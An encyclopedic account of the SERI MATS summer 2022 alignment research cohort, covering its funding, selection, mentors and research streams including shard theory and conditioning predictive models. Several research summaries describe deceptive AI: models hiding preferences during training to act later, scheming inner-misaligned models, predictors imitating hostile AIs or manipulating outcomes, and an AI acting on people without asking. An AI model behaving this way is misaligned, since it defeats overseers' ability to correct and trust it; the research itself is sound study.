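# The SERI MATS summer 2022 cohort

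## What was the summer 2022 cohort, and how did it run?

The SERI MATS summer 2022 cohort was a group of 31 newcomers to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Seven established researchers mentored them. MATS stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, and SERI is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, where the program began. The scholars read and discussed research online, did a short trial project for a mentor, and then spent eight weeks doing research in person in Berkeley, California. This was the program's second run, so it is also called MATS 2.0. The first was a small trial, and MATS now calls summer 2022 its "first full-scale program".

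### SERI and the first trial

SERI grew out of a Stanford course called "Preventing Human Extinction". Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at the medical school, proposed the course in an email to Paul Edwards, whom he had never met. Edwards had spent decades studying climate change and, before that, the role of computers in nuclear war. By its second year the course had about 100 students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). Its four topics were climate change, nuclear war, plague and uncontrollable AI. The two professors became co-leaders of SERI, which launched on 15 May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

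At first SERI had little to do with alignment research. It offered undergraduates $7,500 for a summer project, and the students who applied wrote mostly about climate change. Students had to find a mentor in order to apply, a rule that resembles MATS's focus on mentorship. Open Philanthropy, which funded the stipends, also recommended $1.5 million over two years for SERI's work with students.

MATS began in autumn 2021 with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The organisers asked discussion leaders from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on alignment, to name promising participants, then interviewed those people. Those accepted were paid to spend 10 hours a week for six weeks on Hubinger's reading list. Each also wrote a post that clarified and expanded on a piece of existing research Hubinger had picked. The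 organisers planned to publish ten to fifteen of these posts, called distillations, in December 2021. Hubinger was to judge every post and use them to choose who would go on to two months of research on problems from his own list.

The organisers used "alignment theory" fairly narrowly, to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. A distillation is a good test for that kind of work because it needs no computing budget and soon shows whether the writer has followed the argument. It is a weaker test of whether the writer can come up with anything new.

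### The plan of April 2022

The organisers took open applications for the second run. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) set out the plan on 27 April and named six mentors: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Each mentor wrote their own selection questions, and there was no common entrance test. The answers had to give the mentor enough information to choose people they would be happy to work with. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions in full.

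The ideal applicant knew the field about as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, had done technical research before (in machine learning, mathematics, physics or neuroscience, for example) and strongly wanted a career in alignment research. Applications were originally due on 15 May, but on 14 May Kidd moved the deadline to 22 May and kept 27 May as the date for results. One applicant commented on the copy of *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* on the forum LessWrong that 27 May was over everywhere on Earth and nobody had heard anything, then edited the comment to add that an acceptance letter had just arrived. The first online week was due to start on 6 June, so successful applicants had little more than a week to rearrange their summer.

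| Phase | Planned dates, 2022 | Work | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reading | 6 June to 1 July | Readings and group discussions on one research agenda, about 10 hours a week | None until the end of the sprint |
| Research sprint | 4 to 15 July | Trial project with a mentor, to test fit | $6,000 for completing both online phases |
| Berkeley | 25 July to 16 September | Intensive research with the mentor | $16,000 at the end, with expenses covered |

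The reading phase therefore took about 40 hours. The two-week sprint mattered more, because scholars would go on to Berkeley only "assuming all goes well" during it. The program promised those who went accommodation, office space and events where they could meet the Bay Area's alignment researchers. Students from abroad would enter the United States on a B-1 business visitor visa. The organisers also offered to keep funding promising scholars after September, at the mentors' discretion.

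The online part seems to have kept roughly to schedule, since several scholars published posts on 18 July, the Monday after the sprint was due to end. As for Berkeley, *SERI MATS Program*, the announcement of the next cohort, promised seminars and workshops two or three times a week and described this as similar to the summer. It also told scholars to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, a minimum the summer announcement had not set.

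### Why the organisers filtered so hard

Kidd and his co-authors added a section on their theory of change, which explains how the program's activities were supposed to do good. Most of the design follows from its claim that mentor time was the scarce resource. An established researcher can supervise only a few people, and time spent on a struggling scholar is taken from the mentor's own research or from other scholars. The organisers therefore said they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant".

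Any selection process accepts some weak applicants and rejects some strong ones, and without a better test, a program can reduce one mistake only by making more of the other. MATS set a high bar, so a rejection in May 2022 was weak evidence that the applicant lacked ability. Mentors also already considered the people they accepted strong before the program had taught them anything, so it is harder to credit the program for their later success.

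The strict filter seems somewhat at odds with the organisers' belief that a large population of people could do alignment research but were held back by mundane obstacles: they knew no one who could mentor them, had no peers to discuss research with, lacked financial stability, or were not in a position to take risks. The filter and the belief are compatible if talent is plentiful and supervision is scarce. But in that case a strict filter still leaves most of those people without a mentor, and the way to reach more of them is to recruit more mentors and keep them happy. The organisers put considerable effort into this. They called the program "mentor-centered", offered to adapt its structure to each mentor's wishes, and let mentors leave whenever they wanted. They also preferred that scholars spend their first few months on the mentor's agenda, partly so that mentors would get useful research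 assistance in return for their time.

The program had several mentors with different agendas because Kidd and colleagues regarded alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet settled on shared problems and methods, so nobody could predict with much confidence which line of work would succeed. They wanted to "decorrelate failure", so that one wrong assumption would not make every agenda fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of seven agendas has a 10% chance of success. If they all rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is still 10%. If their chances are independent, it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The expected number of successes is 0.7 in both cases, so diversifying helps only if the first success matters much more than additional ones. That is a reasonable view of a problem that may need only one solution.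 For any real set of mentors, the chance would lie somewhere between the two figures, since researchers who read the same forums and argue with each other every week probably share many assumptions.

Each mentor's separate questions also served this aim, because a central committee with a single ranking would have tended to fill the cohort with people who shared its taste.

On 7 May, while applications were still open, a commenter with the username electroswing pointed out that the design was risky for applicants. The offer of a place in Berkeley depended on a two-week trial, and for a driven undergraduate, a summer plan falling through in July would be a serious setback. Some good people might not apply as a result. The commenter compared the arrangement to a PhD program that admits students into one particular laboratory, where a student who turns out to be a poor fit has to scramble for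 another place. Other PhD programs admit a whole class and let students rotate. The commenter suggested that MATS could do the same with two or three shorter sprints, so that a scholar would drop out only if every mentor turned them down, or could promise unmatched scholars other paid work, such as writing distillations.

electroswing granted that the existing plan would do little harm if more than 90% of scholars went on from the sprint, if hardly anyone could fit more than one project, and if two-week sprints were much more valuable than one-week ones. The first condition matters most, and no public figure shows how many people started the sprint and how many of them reached Berkeley. The $6,000 softened the blow, since a scholar who finished the sprint and went no further would still receive it. By mid-July, however, most other summer positions would have gone. The objection is a good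 one, particularly because the organisers had themselves listed low risk tolerance among the barriers they hoped to remove.

### Mentors, scholars and conflicting counts

The announcement lists six mentors, while MATS later counted seven. The seventh was Mark Xu. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, lists the original six plus Xu as the mentors at the time of the fund's grant to the program. The announcement said only that current mentors "include" the six, so the two lists don't really conflict. Neither list includes Alex Turner, the researcher behind the group known as Team Shard. According to MATS, the mentors' organisations included OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), MIRI, the open-source research group EleutherAI, and the company Aligned AI.

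The cohort had seven mentors for 31 scholars, an average of 4.4 scholars each. The organisers had written that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment theory. At that ratio, this must have meant regular individual meetings, with scholars spending much of the week with each other. The ratio was similar in the summer of 2023, when Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report 60 scholars and 15 mentors.

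The length of the online phase is uncertain. MATS's summary, written years later, counts five weeks, but the plan had six, with four for reading and two for the sprint. A start one week late would explain the difference if the sprint still ended in mid-July, but neither the announcement nor the comments under it mention a delay. MATS may also have misremembered. Both the plan and the summary give eight weeks in Berkeley.

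AGI Safety Fundamentals was almost certainly not part of this cohort's online training, although some accounts say it was. The announcement describes an ideal applicant as already having knowledge at the level of the course. It also describes the online weeks as a study of one research agenda "at the forefront of AI alignment", which an introductory course is not. The next cohort's announcement asks for the same knowledge at entry. The confusion may come from later years, when MATS scholars had discussion groups for a more advanced course, Alignment 201. The requirement was flexible, since applicants needed an equivalent understanding rather than a certificate, and *SERI MATS Program* encouraged people who fell short of the criteria to apply anyway, adding that several past scholars had applied without strong expectations and got in.

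There is no public record of how many people applied in 2022, so the acceptance rate is unknown and it is impossible to tell how selective admission was in practice. Bergal and colleagues write that MATS has generally had many more qualified applicants than places, but they give no number and don't single out that summer. The available counts are for later cohorts. Kidd, in *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, gives 1,221 scholar applications for MATS 6.0, the summer 2024 cohort, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* starts its comparison with that same cohort. The program was far better known by then, so these counts are almost no help in estimating the number for 2022.

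### What the cohort cost

A scholar who completed the whole program received $22,000, so stipends for 31 scholars came to at most $682,000. If the 31 includes only those who reached Berkeley, each person who stopped after the sprint would add $6,000.

Open Philanthropy recommended three grants for the cohort totaling $1,008,127, or about $32,500 per scholar. The money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which worked with SERI on the program. If every scholar received the maximum stipend, about $326,000 would remain, or $10,500 per scholar, which is not much for eight weeks of Bay Area housing, office space and events, plus whatever the program paid its staff. Open Philanthropy had recommended $195,000 for the trial round and would recommend $2,047,268 for the third cohort, so its support grew about fivefold and then doubled.

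The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to individuals and projects, also awarded SERI MATS $316,000 in June 2022. Adding all of it to Open Philanthropy's grants gives $1,324,127, or about $42,700 a scholar, but some of the fund's grant may have gone to the next cohort. The winter cohort's announcement thanks the fund for paying the scholars' stipends, and the fund's public list of grants up to April 2023 has no separate grant for those stipends. The fund also paid Victor Warlop $27,000 retroactively for managing the first two rounds, so at least part of the organisers' work had gone unpaid until then.

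The likely range is therefore $32,500 to $43,000 a scholar, but the true cost could be lower or higher. Open Philanthropy updated its figure in January 2023, four months after the scholars were due to leave Berkeley, and did not explain the change. The total might include support for scholars who stayed on, in which case the summer cost less. The cost could also be higher, because the grants may not cover the value of the mentors' time or the full cost of the offices, and they exclude the separate grants that several scholars later won to continue their research. Mentor time is the most important of these omissions, since the organisers considered it their scarcest resource.

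## What did John Wentworth's scholars and Team Shard work on?

John Wentworth's scholars designed a scheme for reading a person's values out of an AI's model of the world, studied the geometry of neural networks, surveyed the whole alignment field, and tried to work out how trained systems come to have values. Wentworth's own research was narrower. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, describe him as trying to clear up basic confusions about agency. He wanted to know what kinds of agents tend to come out of evolution, markets and machine-learning training, and whether very different minds end up with the same concepts, such as "tree" or "person". The organisers generally preferred scholars to start on their mentor's agenda, but Wentworth's scholars seem to have had more freedom, since some spent the summer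 on a plan he apparently thought was mistaken.

### Wentworth's workshops

The organisers hoped to turn scholars into researchers "capable of pursuing original agendas", and Wentworth's workshops look like practice for that. The detailed public account of them, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, is by a scholar whom Wentworth calls Rohan and describes the next cohort. Rohan missed the fourth session of the third week because it fell on Thanksgiving, 24 November 2022, which fits the winter training that began on 7 November. Rohan mentions that Wentworth also gave scholars feedback on their project ideas in the previous program, and later wrote a post about the recurring themes. Otherwise the winter exercises are only a guide to what the summer scholars probably did.

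Participants met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. In one exercise, one person listed as many alignment proposals as possible, a partner tried to break them, and the first person tried to fix them. When the group repeated this four weeks later, they looked for failures that recurred across proposals, which Wentworth considers the core problems. Another exercise was to write a program for an imaginary computer that finishes any calculation within microseconds. The program might have to find human concepts inside a neural network, for example. Because speed is not an obstacle, anything that still prevents participants from writing the program is a gap in understanding.

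The experiments went less well. Rohan and several others got stuck trying to measure the curvature around a trained network's solution. Wentworth agreed in a comment that many exercises needed more time. He also thought he had botched the session on mathematical conjectures, where people turned an intuitive idea into a definition but never claimed that anything followed from it.

### The July sprint

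At least three posts came out of the sprint on one geometrical question. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it does its task. Networks with very different parameters can do equally well. A team that included Stephen Fowler and Peter S. Park asked in *Race Along Rashomon Ridge* (2022) whether one such network can be changed into another in small steps without getting worse on the way. If it can, researchers might be able to follow this "ridge" of good networks to one that people can understand.

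The team reproduced a 2018 result by Garipov and colleagues. They connected two separately trained image classifiers, each with about 270,000 parameters, by a curve along which loss stayed low. A commenter, Buck, pointed out that such a path doesn't always exist. The equation a × b = 1 has the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but any continuous path between them must pass through a = 0, where the product is 0. The team replied that they meant only networks with far more parameters than their task requires. Buck had already doubted that advanced AI systems would be such networks, because the real world is probably "larger" than any network trained on it.

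In *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, Udell, Park and NickyP (2022) predicted that all the networks on a ridge would share a "skeleton" of essential connections, so that stripping away the rest would make two networks more alike. They trained two networks to classify small photographs, pushed unneeded weights towards zero and deleted the smallest. Then they compared the networks' answers on handwritten digits, which neither had seen before. Accuracy on the photographs mostly held up, but the networks did not become more alike. Another of Wentworth's teams expected tiny networks to settle mostly in the flattest regions available, but they most often settled in slightly less flat ones. These were reasonable results for a week or two of work.

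### "Finding Goals in the World Model"

Gillen, Larsen and James H. (2022) make the stream's most developed proposal in *Finding Goals in the World Model*. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human breadth of ability, arrives fairly soon and resembles EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of its environment and plans by searching within it. They also assume that programmers write the search themselves, designing it to look for actions that score highly on an explicit utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible future. Programmers could then give the system a goal by supplying the right utility function instead of training the goal into it. The proposal is to extract this function from what the AI has already learned about people.

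The AI first learns a world model, which the programmers judge only by how well it predicts observations. While it learns, a program called the "Agentometer" searches the model for things that behave like agents, and a classifier picks out one person, the operator. The result is a set of guesses about the operator's policy, meaning what they would do in any situation. A "Utiliscope" then uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, to find the utility function that best explains the policy. When the estimate is good enough, the programmers attach the search, which picks the actions that the world model predicts will lead to futures the operator values. The estimate of what the operator wants should improve as the world model improves.

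The Utiliscope needs a way to compare candidate utility functions. Gillen and his co-authors took one from the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose more rigorous alignment proposal, PreDCA, they had simplified. For a policy π and a utility function U, they define the policy's intelligence as

g(π|U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy gets at least as much expected utility as π]

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the operator, g is 10. (The authors leave out the base of the logarithm, but base 2 fits the powers of 2 that follow.) They then weight each utility function by

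P(U) ∝ 2^g(π|U) × 2^−K(U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The best candidates are therefore simple functions that the operator seems very good at satisfying.

Suppose one utility function takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2¹⁰ does as well on it as the operator. Its weight is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰. Another takes 25 bits, but only one random policy in 2¹⁶ does as well as the operator, so its weight is 2¹⁶ × 2⁻²⁵ = 2⁻⁹. The longer function gets twice the weight because the operator's apparent competence is six bits higher, which more than offsets the five extra bits of description.

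This affects how the scheme treats human error. The authors expect it to cope with irrational people by attributing their mistakes to lower intelligence rather than to a strange exception in the utility function. But if the 25-bit function is just the 20-bit one plus an exception that makes the operator's mistakes look deliberate, the scheme still chooses the 25-bit function. The authors accept that the balance between simplicity and intelligence probably shouldn't be one to one, and would set it by testing which balance recovers the goals of simpler agents.

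A commenter raised a related problem from the work of Stuart Armstrong, another of the summer's mentors. Simplicity alone cannot separate what a fallible agent wants from how well it pursues it. One author replied that favouring intelligent agents solves this, but that seems insufficient. Suppose a utility function rewards doing exactly what the operator does. By that standard the operator is perfect, so g is enormous, and the function takes little more space to describe than the operator's behaviour. The formula could easily prefer this uninformative answer to a sensible one. A footnote to the post gives a better reply, which is to let the weight rise with intelligence up to a point and then fall, since people are intelligent but not perfect.

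Another commenter worried about an AI that acts on its current estimate without allowing for what it could still learn. For example, the AI might think there is a 60% chance that people would like permanent artificial bliss. Bliss is worth 100 to them if they would like it and −100 if they wouldn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead has an expected value of 20. Asking first and respecting the answer has an expected value of 60, because the AI would go ahead only with people who want it. But if the AI uses its current estimate to value bliss at 20 whatever people answer, it values asking at only 60% of 20, or 12, and goes ahead without asking. The commenter saw nothing in the design that would prevent this.

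Gillen and colleagues supplied many objections of their own:

- A system trained as a single piece may outperform one made of separate parts and reach AGI first. They answered that separate parts might learn from less data, and that alignment researchers were neglecting this possibility.
- Powerful search may be too complicated to write by hand. They hoped that a simple search could carry out a more complex one by writing down a plan and repeatedly editing it.
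- The Agentometer may pick out a chess program, a thermostat-like device or evolution itself, all of which can look more competent than a person at some simple goal. The classifier would have to be very reliable.
- People may not behave enough like maximisers of any utility function, in which case the scheme would return a goal the operator would reject. The authors thought this less likely than not.
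- Learned parts of the system might develop goals of their own. This is the problem of inner alignment, making a trained system pursue the goal it was trained on and not another that it learned along the way.

They were also unsure which worlds to use when measuring intelligence. Starting from the AI's present beliefs gives odd results for an agent that is about to die, while favouring simple worlds rewards agents that do well in unrealistic toy settings.

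Gillen had started out thinking inner alignment was a side issue for this type of AI, but by the end he considered it the main problem with the plan. He also saw that nobody knew how to find the "computations" inside a neural network's world model, which the plan required, and better understood why Kosoy's theory was so elaborate. Larsen agreed with him on both points and stopped believing that systems like EfficientZero would lead to AGI. James H. still thought the modular design might help, though less than he had expected, and wanted to test the definitions on examples closer to real neural networks. The team had built only a very small version, with short lists of possible goals, policies and worlds.

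The three scholars, all newcomers, examined their own plan for building a safe AI and found that it did not work. The project still looks like rather good training, because they made a vague hope precise enough to find where it fails. Others also worked on how to measure goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal measure of how far a system's behaviour is directed at a given utility function, with algorithms for computing it. Its method adapts an existing form of inverse reinforcement learning, and nothing suggests that it drew on the scholars' post.

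### Larsen and Lifland's map of the field

Larsen also spent part of the summer surveying other people's research. He wrote about 85% of the overview with Lifland, mostly while he was Wentworth's scholar. The two spent about 75 hours on it and published it on 29 August 2022. It summarises 24 organisations, researchers and approaches, usually with Larsen's blunt opinion of each. He gave theory of Kosoy's kind a less than 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, days after he had published a plan based on her work.

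Larsen and Lifland expected their overview to contain mistakes and counted on readers to correct them. Thomas Woodside prompted them to rewrite the entry on the Center for AI Safety, where he worked. Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk corrected the entries on their organizations, and Adam Gleave supplied the description of the Fund for Alignment Research, where he was a board member. This was an efficient way for a newcomer to get an hour's worth of attention from people who would otherwise be hard to reach. Later introductions and surveys linked to the overview, as did MATS's own strategy curriculum in March 2024. Measured by its usefulness to others, it may be the stream's most successful product, even though it contains no new alignment technique.

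### Team Shard

Team Shard was a loose group working on shard theory. *Team Shard Status Report* (Udell, 2022), dated 9 August, describes the group as "on paper siloed under" Wentworth's stream and names Udell, Michael Einhorn and Quintin Pope as its core. According to shard theory, a trained AI will have several values, called "shards", each active in some situations and not others, whereas many alignment researchers ask what single goal it will have. People care more about a friend they can see, for instance, perhaps because they learned to care in that friend's presence. The theory holds that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a system comes to care about things that regularly preceded reward, and not about reward itself. If researchers understood which training produces which shards, they could try to give an AI the ones they want.

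The team planned to test this on an AI that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player tries to reach a coin. In training, getting the coin coincides with other things, and the agent might come to value these proxies too. They would put the agent in unfamiliar levels where it had to give up one thing it might value to reach another. If it went out of its way for something, it must value that thing at least a little. Shard theory mostly predicted that the agent would value all the proxies it had met. Udell wrote that the theory would be very nearly refuted if the agent valued only coins.

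But earlier researchers had already found a CoinRun agent that ran to the right end of the level and ignored the coin. When a commenter asked about this result, the team admitted they had not properly considered it in their early planning. This result badly weakened the test because it had already made the outcome most damaging to shard theory unlikely. The team switched from CoinRun to text adventures, where they expected to learn more about how training conditions shape values.

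They also had some evidence from Minecraft. Karolis Ramanauskas gave a stack of diamonds to an OpenAI agent that could, at its best, make a diamond pickaxe in four minutes from the start of a game. Instead of immediately making pickaxes, it punched trees and made basic tools, as if it valued the usual steps for their own sake. Udell cautioned that the agent's designers had rewarded those steps directly, and that the agent was incompetent enough that it might have been confused. A diamond pickaxe also requires sticks and a crafting table, both made from wood, so an agent with only diamonds has to punch a tree whatever it values. Only the tools it didn't need are evidence that it valued the steps themselves, and that evidence is weak.

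One commenter thought the planned experiments would miss the real disagreement. The commenter argued that everybody expects weak systems to follow crude rules of thumb. If shard theory is wrong, it is probably because smarter systems drop these rules and pursue something else, and an agent playing CoinRun is too simple to show that. Another commenter could not see how the theory differed from the older idea that training can produce a system with its own goals. The team replied that they were betting that particular training choices would lead to particular values in ways researchers could predict. That does distinguish the theory from the older idea, but by August the team had not demonstrated any such link.

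*The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* (2022) set out the team's larger plan. The team would learn how training forms values, build tools to read a language model's reasoning as the model writes it out, and use both to instil a chosen value, such as niceness, in a powerful model. Researchers would then use this model to help solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team conceded that the first two steps contain almost all of the original difficulty. By then they were trying to train GPT-J, an openly available language model, to play text adventures. The smaller GPT-2 had kept inventing moves, such as writing that it had already taken the gold out of a locked box.

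A long and scathing comment followed, apparently from Wentworth. He argued that words are at best a trace of a system's thoughts, that a language model does not store whatever values it has as English sentences, and that behaviour reveals little about what goes on inside. He would have started with toy models, where researchers can work out what to look for. The team replied that very simple agents might teach them nothing about powerful ones, and that agents in harder games were too clumsy for anyone to tell their values from their mistakes. If they forced a language model to do most of its thinking on a written scratchpad, they could at least read that part. They called the hidden remainder "a serious worry" and planned to examine it with other tools.

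When someone suggested that even an incomplete readable monologue would have some value, Wentworth replied that small benefits are worthless unless they add up with other work. This reply is too harsh if the aim is to catch some dangerous plans, since a partial record can still expose one. It is fairer when applied to the team's actual aim of discovering how values form, because a model's written reasons could be a poor guide to that.

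### Alex Turner and the later Team Shard

People now associate Team Shard with Alex Turner, who had developed shard theory with Pope in early 2022, but his role that summer is less clear. Kidd and colleagues did not name him as a mentor in April, Udell placed the team under Wentworth, and Turner is not among the five people thanked in the team's alignment plan. However, Udell wrote that the wider group included others who appeared as authors on its posts, so Turner most likely contributed as a co-founder of the theory and an informal collaborator. The organisers first listed him as a mentor for the winter cohort, in *SERI MATS Program*, along with Pope, who had been a scholar only months earlier.

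That winter Turner's scholars Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer studied the internal workings of a maze-solving network. Turner considers the team's later experiments strong evidence that AI systems learn a mixture of goals, which are activated by different situations. Lisa Thiergart, another scholar from that cohort, worked on changing what GPT-2-XL writes without retraining it, by adding a vector to its internal activity. Turner and Cloud, who have run the stream together since MATS's seventh cohort, also list work on removing unwanted knowledge from models and on gradient routing, a way to control which parts of a network learn what.

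This is a much better record than the summer's experiments suggested, although it is hard to tell how much of it depended on shard theory being true. MATS's *Team Shard* credits the theory with helping researchers arrive at steering vectors, but still lists giving it a firmer mathematical basis as a project for future scholars. In August 2022 the team hoped to find quantitative laws connecting training to values, but the stream mostly produced practical methods for changing how models behave.

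## What did the scholars of Evan Hubinger and the other mentors produce?

Much of the work from Evan Hubinger's stream concerned a proposal to treat a language model purely as a predictor of text and get useful research out of it by describing a situation in which someone would have written that research. Two scholars posted about the idea in July 2022. A long paper on it, written with Hubinger, and a conference paper on forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict followed within a year. There is much less on record from the other mentors' streams.

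### The July posts

The *MATS Program* list on the forum LessWrong has at least nine posts from 15 to 19 July, around the planned end of the research sprint, including five from 18 July. Some were distillations of existing research. One explained Hubinger's "training stories", a format in which developers set out what they want a model to do internally and why their training should produce it. Another, by Rubi Hudson, covered a proposal by the researcher Abram Demski for getting a model to reveal what it knows.

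Johannes Treutlein and Arun Jose published their work two minutes apart on 18 July, and both named Hubinger as their mentor. Treutlein credited Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds with most of the basic idea, and Jose credited a pseudonymous writer, Janus. The scholars mainly worked through what could go wrong.

A language model learns to continue a document with text that would plausibly come next. Someone who wants alignment research could therefore describe a world in which the research has gone well and have the model predict what people there wrote. Jose thought this might be safer than building an AI that pursues goals, because a predictor favours likely outcomes over extreme ones. If a user asks for a lot of paperclips, it describes someone going to a shop to buy them, whereas an agent built to maximise paperclips would keep looking for ways to get more.

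Treutlein was wary of asking a model for something as ambitious as an alignment textbook from 100 years in the future. Such a book would exist in very few of the futures that are possible under the model's predictions, so small errors in how the model represents the world could greatly change its output. He preferred to have the model draft, criticise and summarise ordinary research posts, then train it further on the results. He accepted that this would be less useful, and that the research might slowly drift in unhelpful directions.

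He also wanted the model to be "myopic", meaning it cares only about its next prediction. Suppose training accidentally gives a model a preference for the word "banana". A myopic model uses the word at once and training corrects it, whereas a model that cares about the future might avoid the word during training to keep the preference and act on it later. Treutlein thought a serious weakness was that a model that can predict what scheming people write already has to represent their schemes, so it may not need to change much to start scheming itself.

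### "Conditioning Predictive Models"

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) developed the proposal in much more detail. Two of the five authors, Treutlein and Hudson, were scholars that summer. Nothing identifies Adam Jermyn or Kate Woolverton as scholars, and Jermyn had already written about the idea when Treutlein published his July post. The paper therefore came only partly out of the cohort.

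"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera is the whole process by which text gets onto the internet and into the training data. Users can tell the model what the camera shows but can't directly tell it what is true. When the authors gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction to a report that claimed to have one. The framing made a large difference, but a document that claims to solve alignment is much easier to predict than one that actually solves it.

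The main danger is that the model may predict text written by a misaligned AI. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990 the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game was a pair of very strong human players, but by 2022 it was a computer. Similarly, the better the research a user asks for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. If that AI were deceptive, an accurate prediction of its text would be deceptive too.

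Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to people publishing a full solution to alignment next year, and 1 in 10,000 to a hostile AI publishing a convincing fake. If a user tells the model that an apparent solution has appeared, the probability that it is the fake is 0.0001 ÷ 0.0011, or about 9%. If human success is ten times less likely, the probability rises to 50%. This matters even if the model isn't superhuman, because even a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence would be a bad source of advice.

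This makes the plan partly circular. Asking for research from the future is fairly safe if the future is likely to contain well-behaved AIs, and dangerous if it isn't, which is when people would most need the help. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest describing worlds without powerful AI and asking only for work that some group of humans could have produced. They would also make requests gradually more ambitious and stop when the answers no longer improved, because going further would add risk without improving the results. These precautions don't help with research that no human society could produce, so at best the method is useful for a limited period.

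Their more optimistic claim is that prediction is the easiest case they know of for inner alignment. A model might behave well in training only because it has some other long-term goal and behaving well lets it survive until it can pursue that goal. Hubinger's earlier argument for expecting this relied on the intended goal being complicated, as "satisfy human preferences" is. In that case, the simpler result of training might be a model with a crude goal of its own that works out what its trainers want and does it. "Predict the next word" is already a simple goal once a model understands the world, so the deceptive model loses most of its advantage in simplicity.

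The authors identify a gap in this argument. The model also needs a rule for what counts as its camera in unfamiliar situations, and that rule may be complicated. A very general rule could lead it to conclude that its training data came from a simulation, perhaps one run by a hostile AI. A deceptive model could avoid learning any such rule by working out which answer would gain it the most power. The authors suggest collecting training data as simply as possible, but they can't show that this would be enough. Their argument is mainly about learning to predict text, and they are less sure how well it applies after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers.

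A later critic argued online that the plan would beat ordinary training on human ratings only if models generalised in an unlikely way. The plan's advantage depends on knowing exactly which situation a prompt leads the model to simulate. If researchers just try prompts until the answers look good, they select for answers that please people, much as ordinary training does. The critic also expected conditioning to get less useful work from a given model, so researchers would have to wait for a larger and more dangerous one to do equally useful work.

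An advocate of the approach largely agreed about current models, but expected companies to build the larger ones anyway. Someone would then have to deal with models that predict manipulated observations or influence what they predict, however the models were used. That is a good reason to study the problems in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, but the advocate concedes much of the case for the plan as a way to make AI safe and doesn't answer the critic's point about prompts.

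### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of a stock market crash can cause one by making people sell. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a powerful predictor might use this effect to make the world easier to predict, for example by causing deaths, since dead people are more predictable than living ones.

The usual way to reward honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast against the outcome so that reporting one's real belief gives the highest expected score. This works only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, an assumption John McCarthy had spelled out in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Treutlein and Hudson dropped that assumption in their December 2022 post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, then wrote a paper with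 Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper. MATS's profile *Johannes Treutlein* confirms that he was in the summer cohort under Hubinger and that the paper appeared at UAI 2023, a conference on uncertainty in AI.

Suppose that announcing a probability p makes an event happen with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. Only p = 0.6 is accurate, because it makes the true probability 0.6 as well. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. Now penalise the forecaster by the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected penalties are:

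- Announcing 0.6: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- Announcing 1: 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20

The forecaster does better by claiming certainty, even though the event has a 20% chance of not happening. In this example the expected penalty simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so it falls as the announced probability p rises. Even an honest forecaster expects some penalty when an event is uncertain, and here making the event more certain reduces the penalty by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds.

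Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the problem. Such a rule makes honesty the only best policy when forecasts don't affect the outcome, but when they do, there are situations with a single accurate forecast in which another forecast scores better. If the way the world responds to a forecast is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

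They also limit how large the error can be. The two-outcome case is short enough to derive here. Let f(p) be the true probability after announcing p, and let G(p) be the expected score for announcing p when p is true, with slope g(p). Under any proper rule the forecaster's expected score is then

G(p) + g(p) × (f(p) − p)

At the best forecast between 0 and 1 the derivative is zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p)

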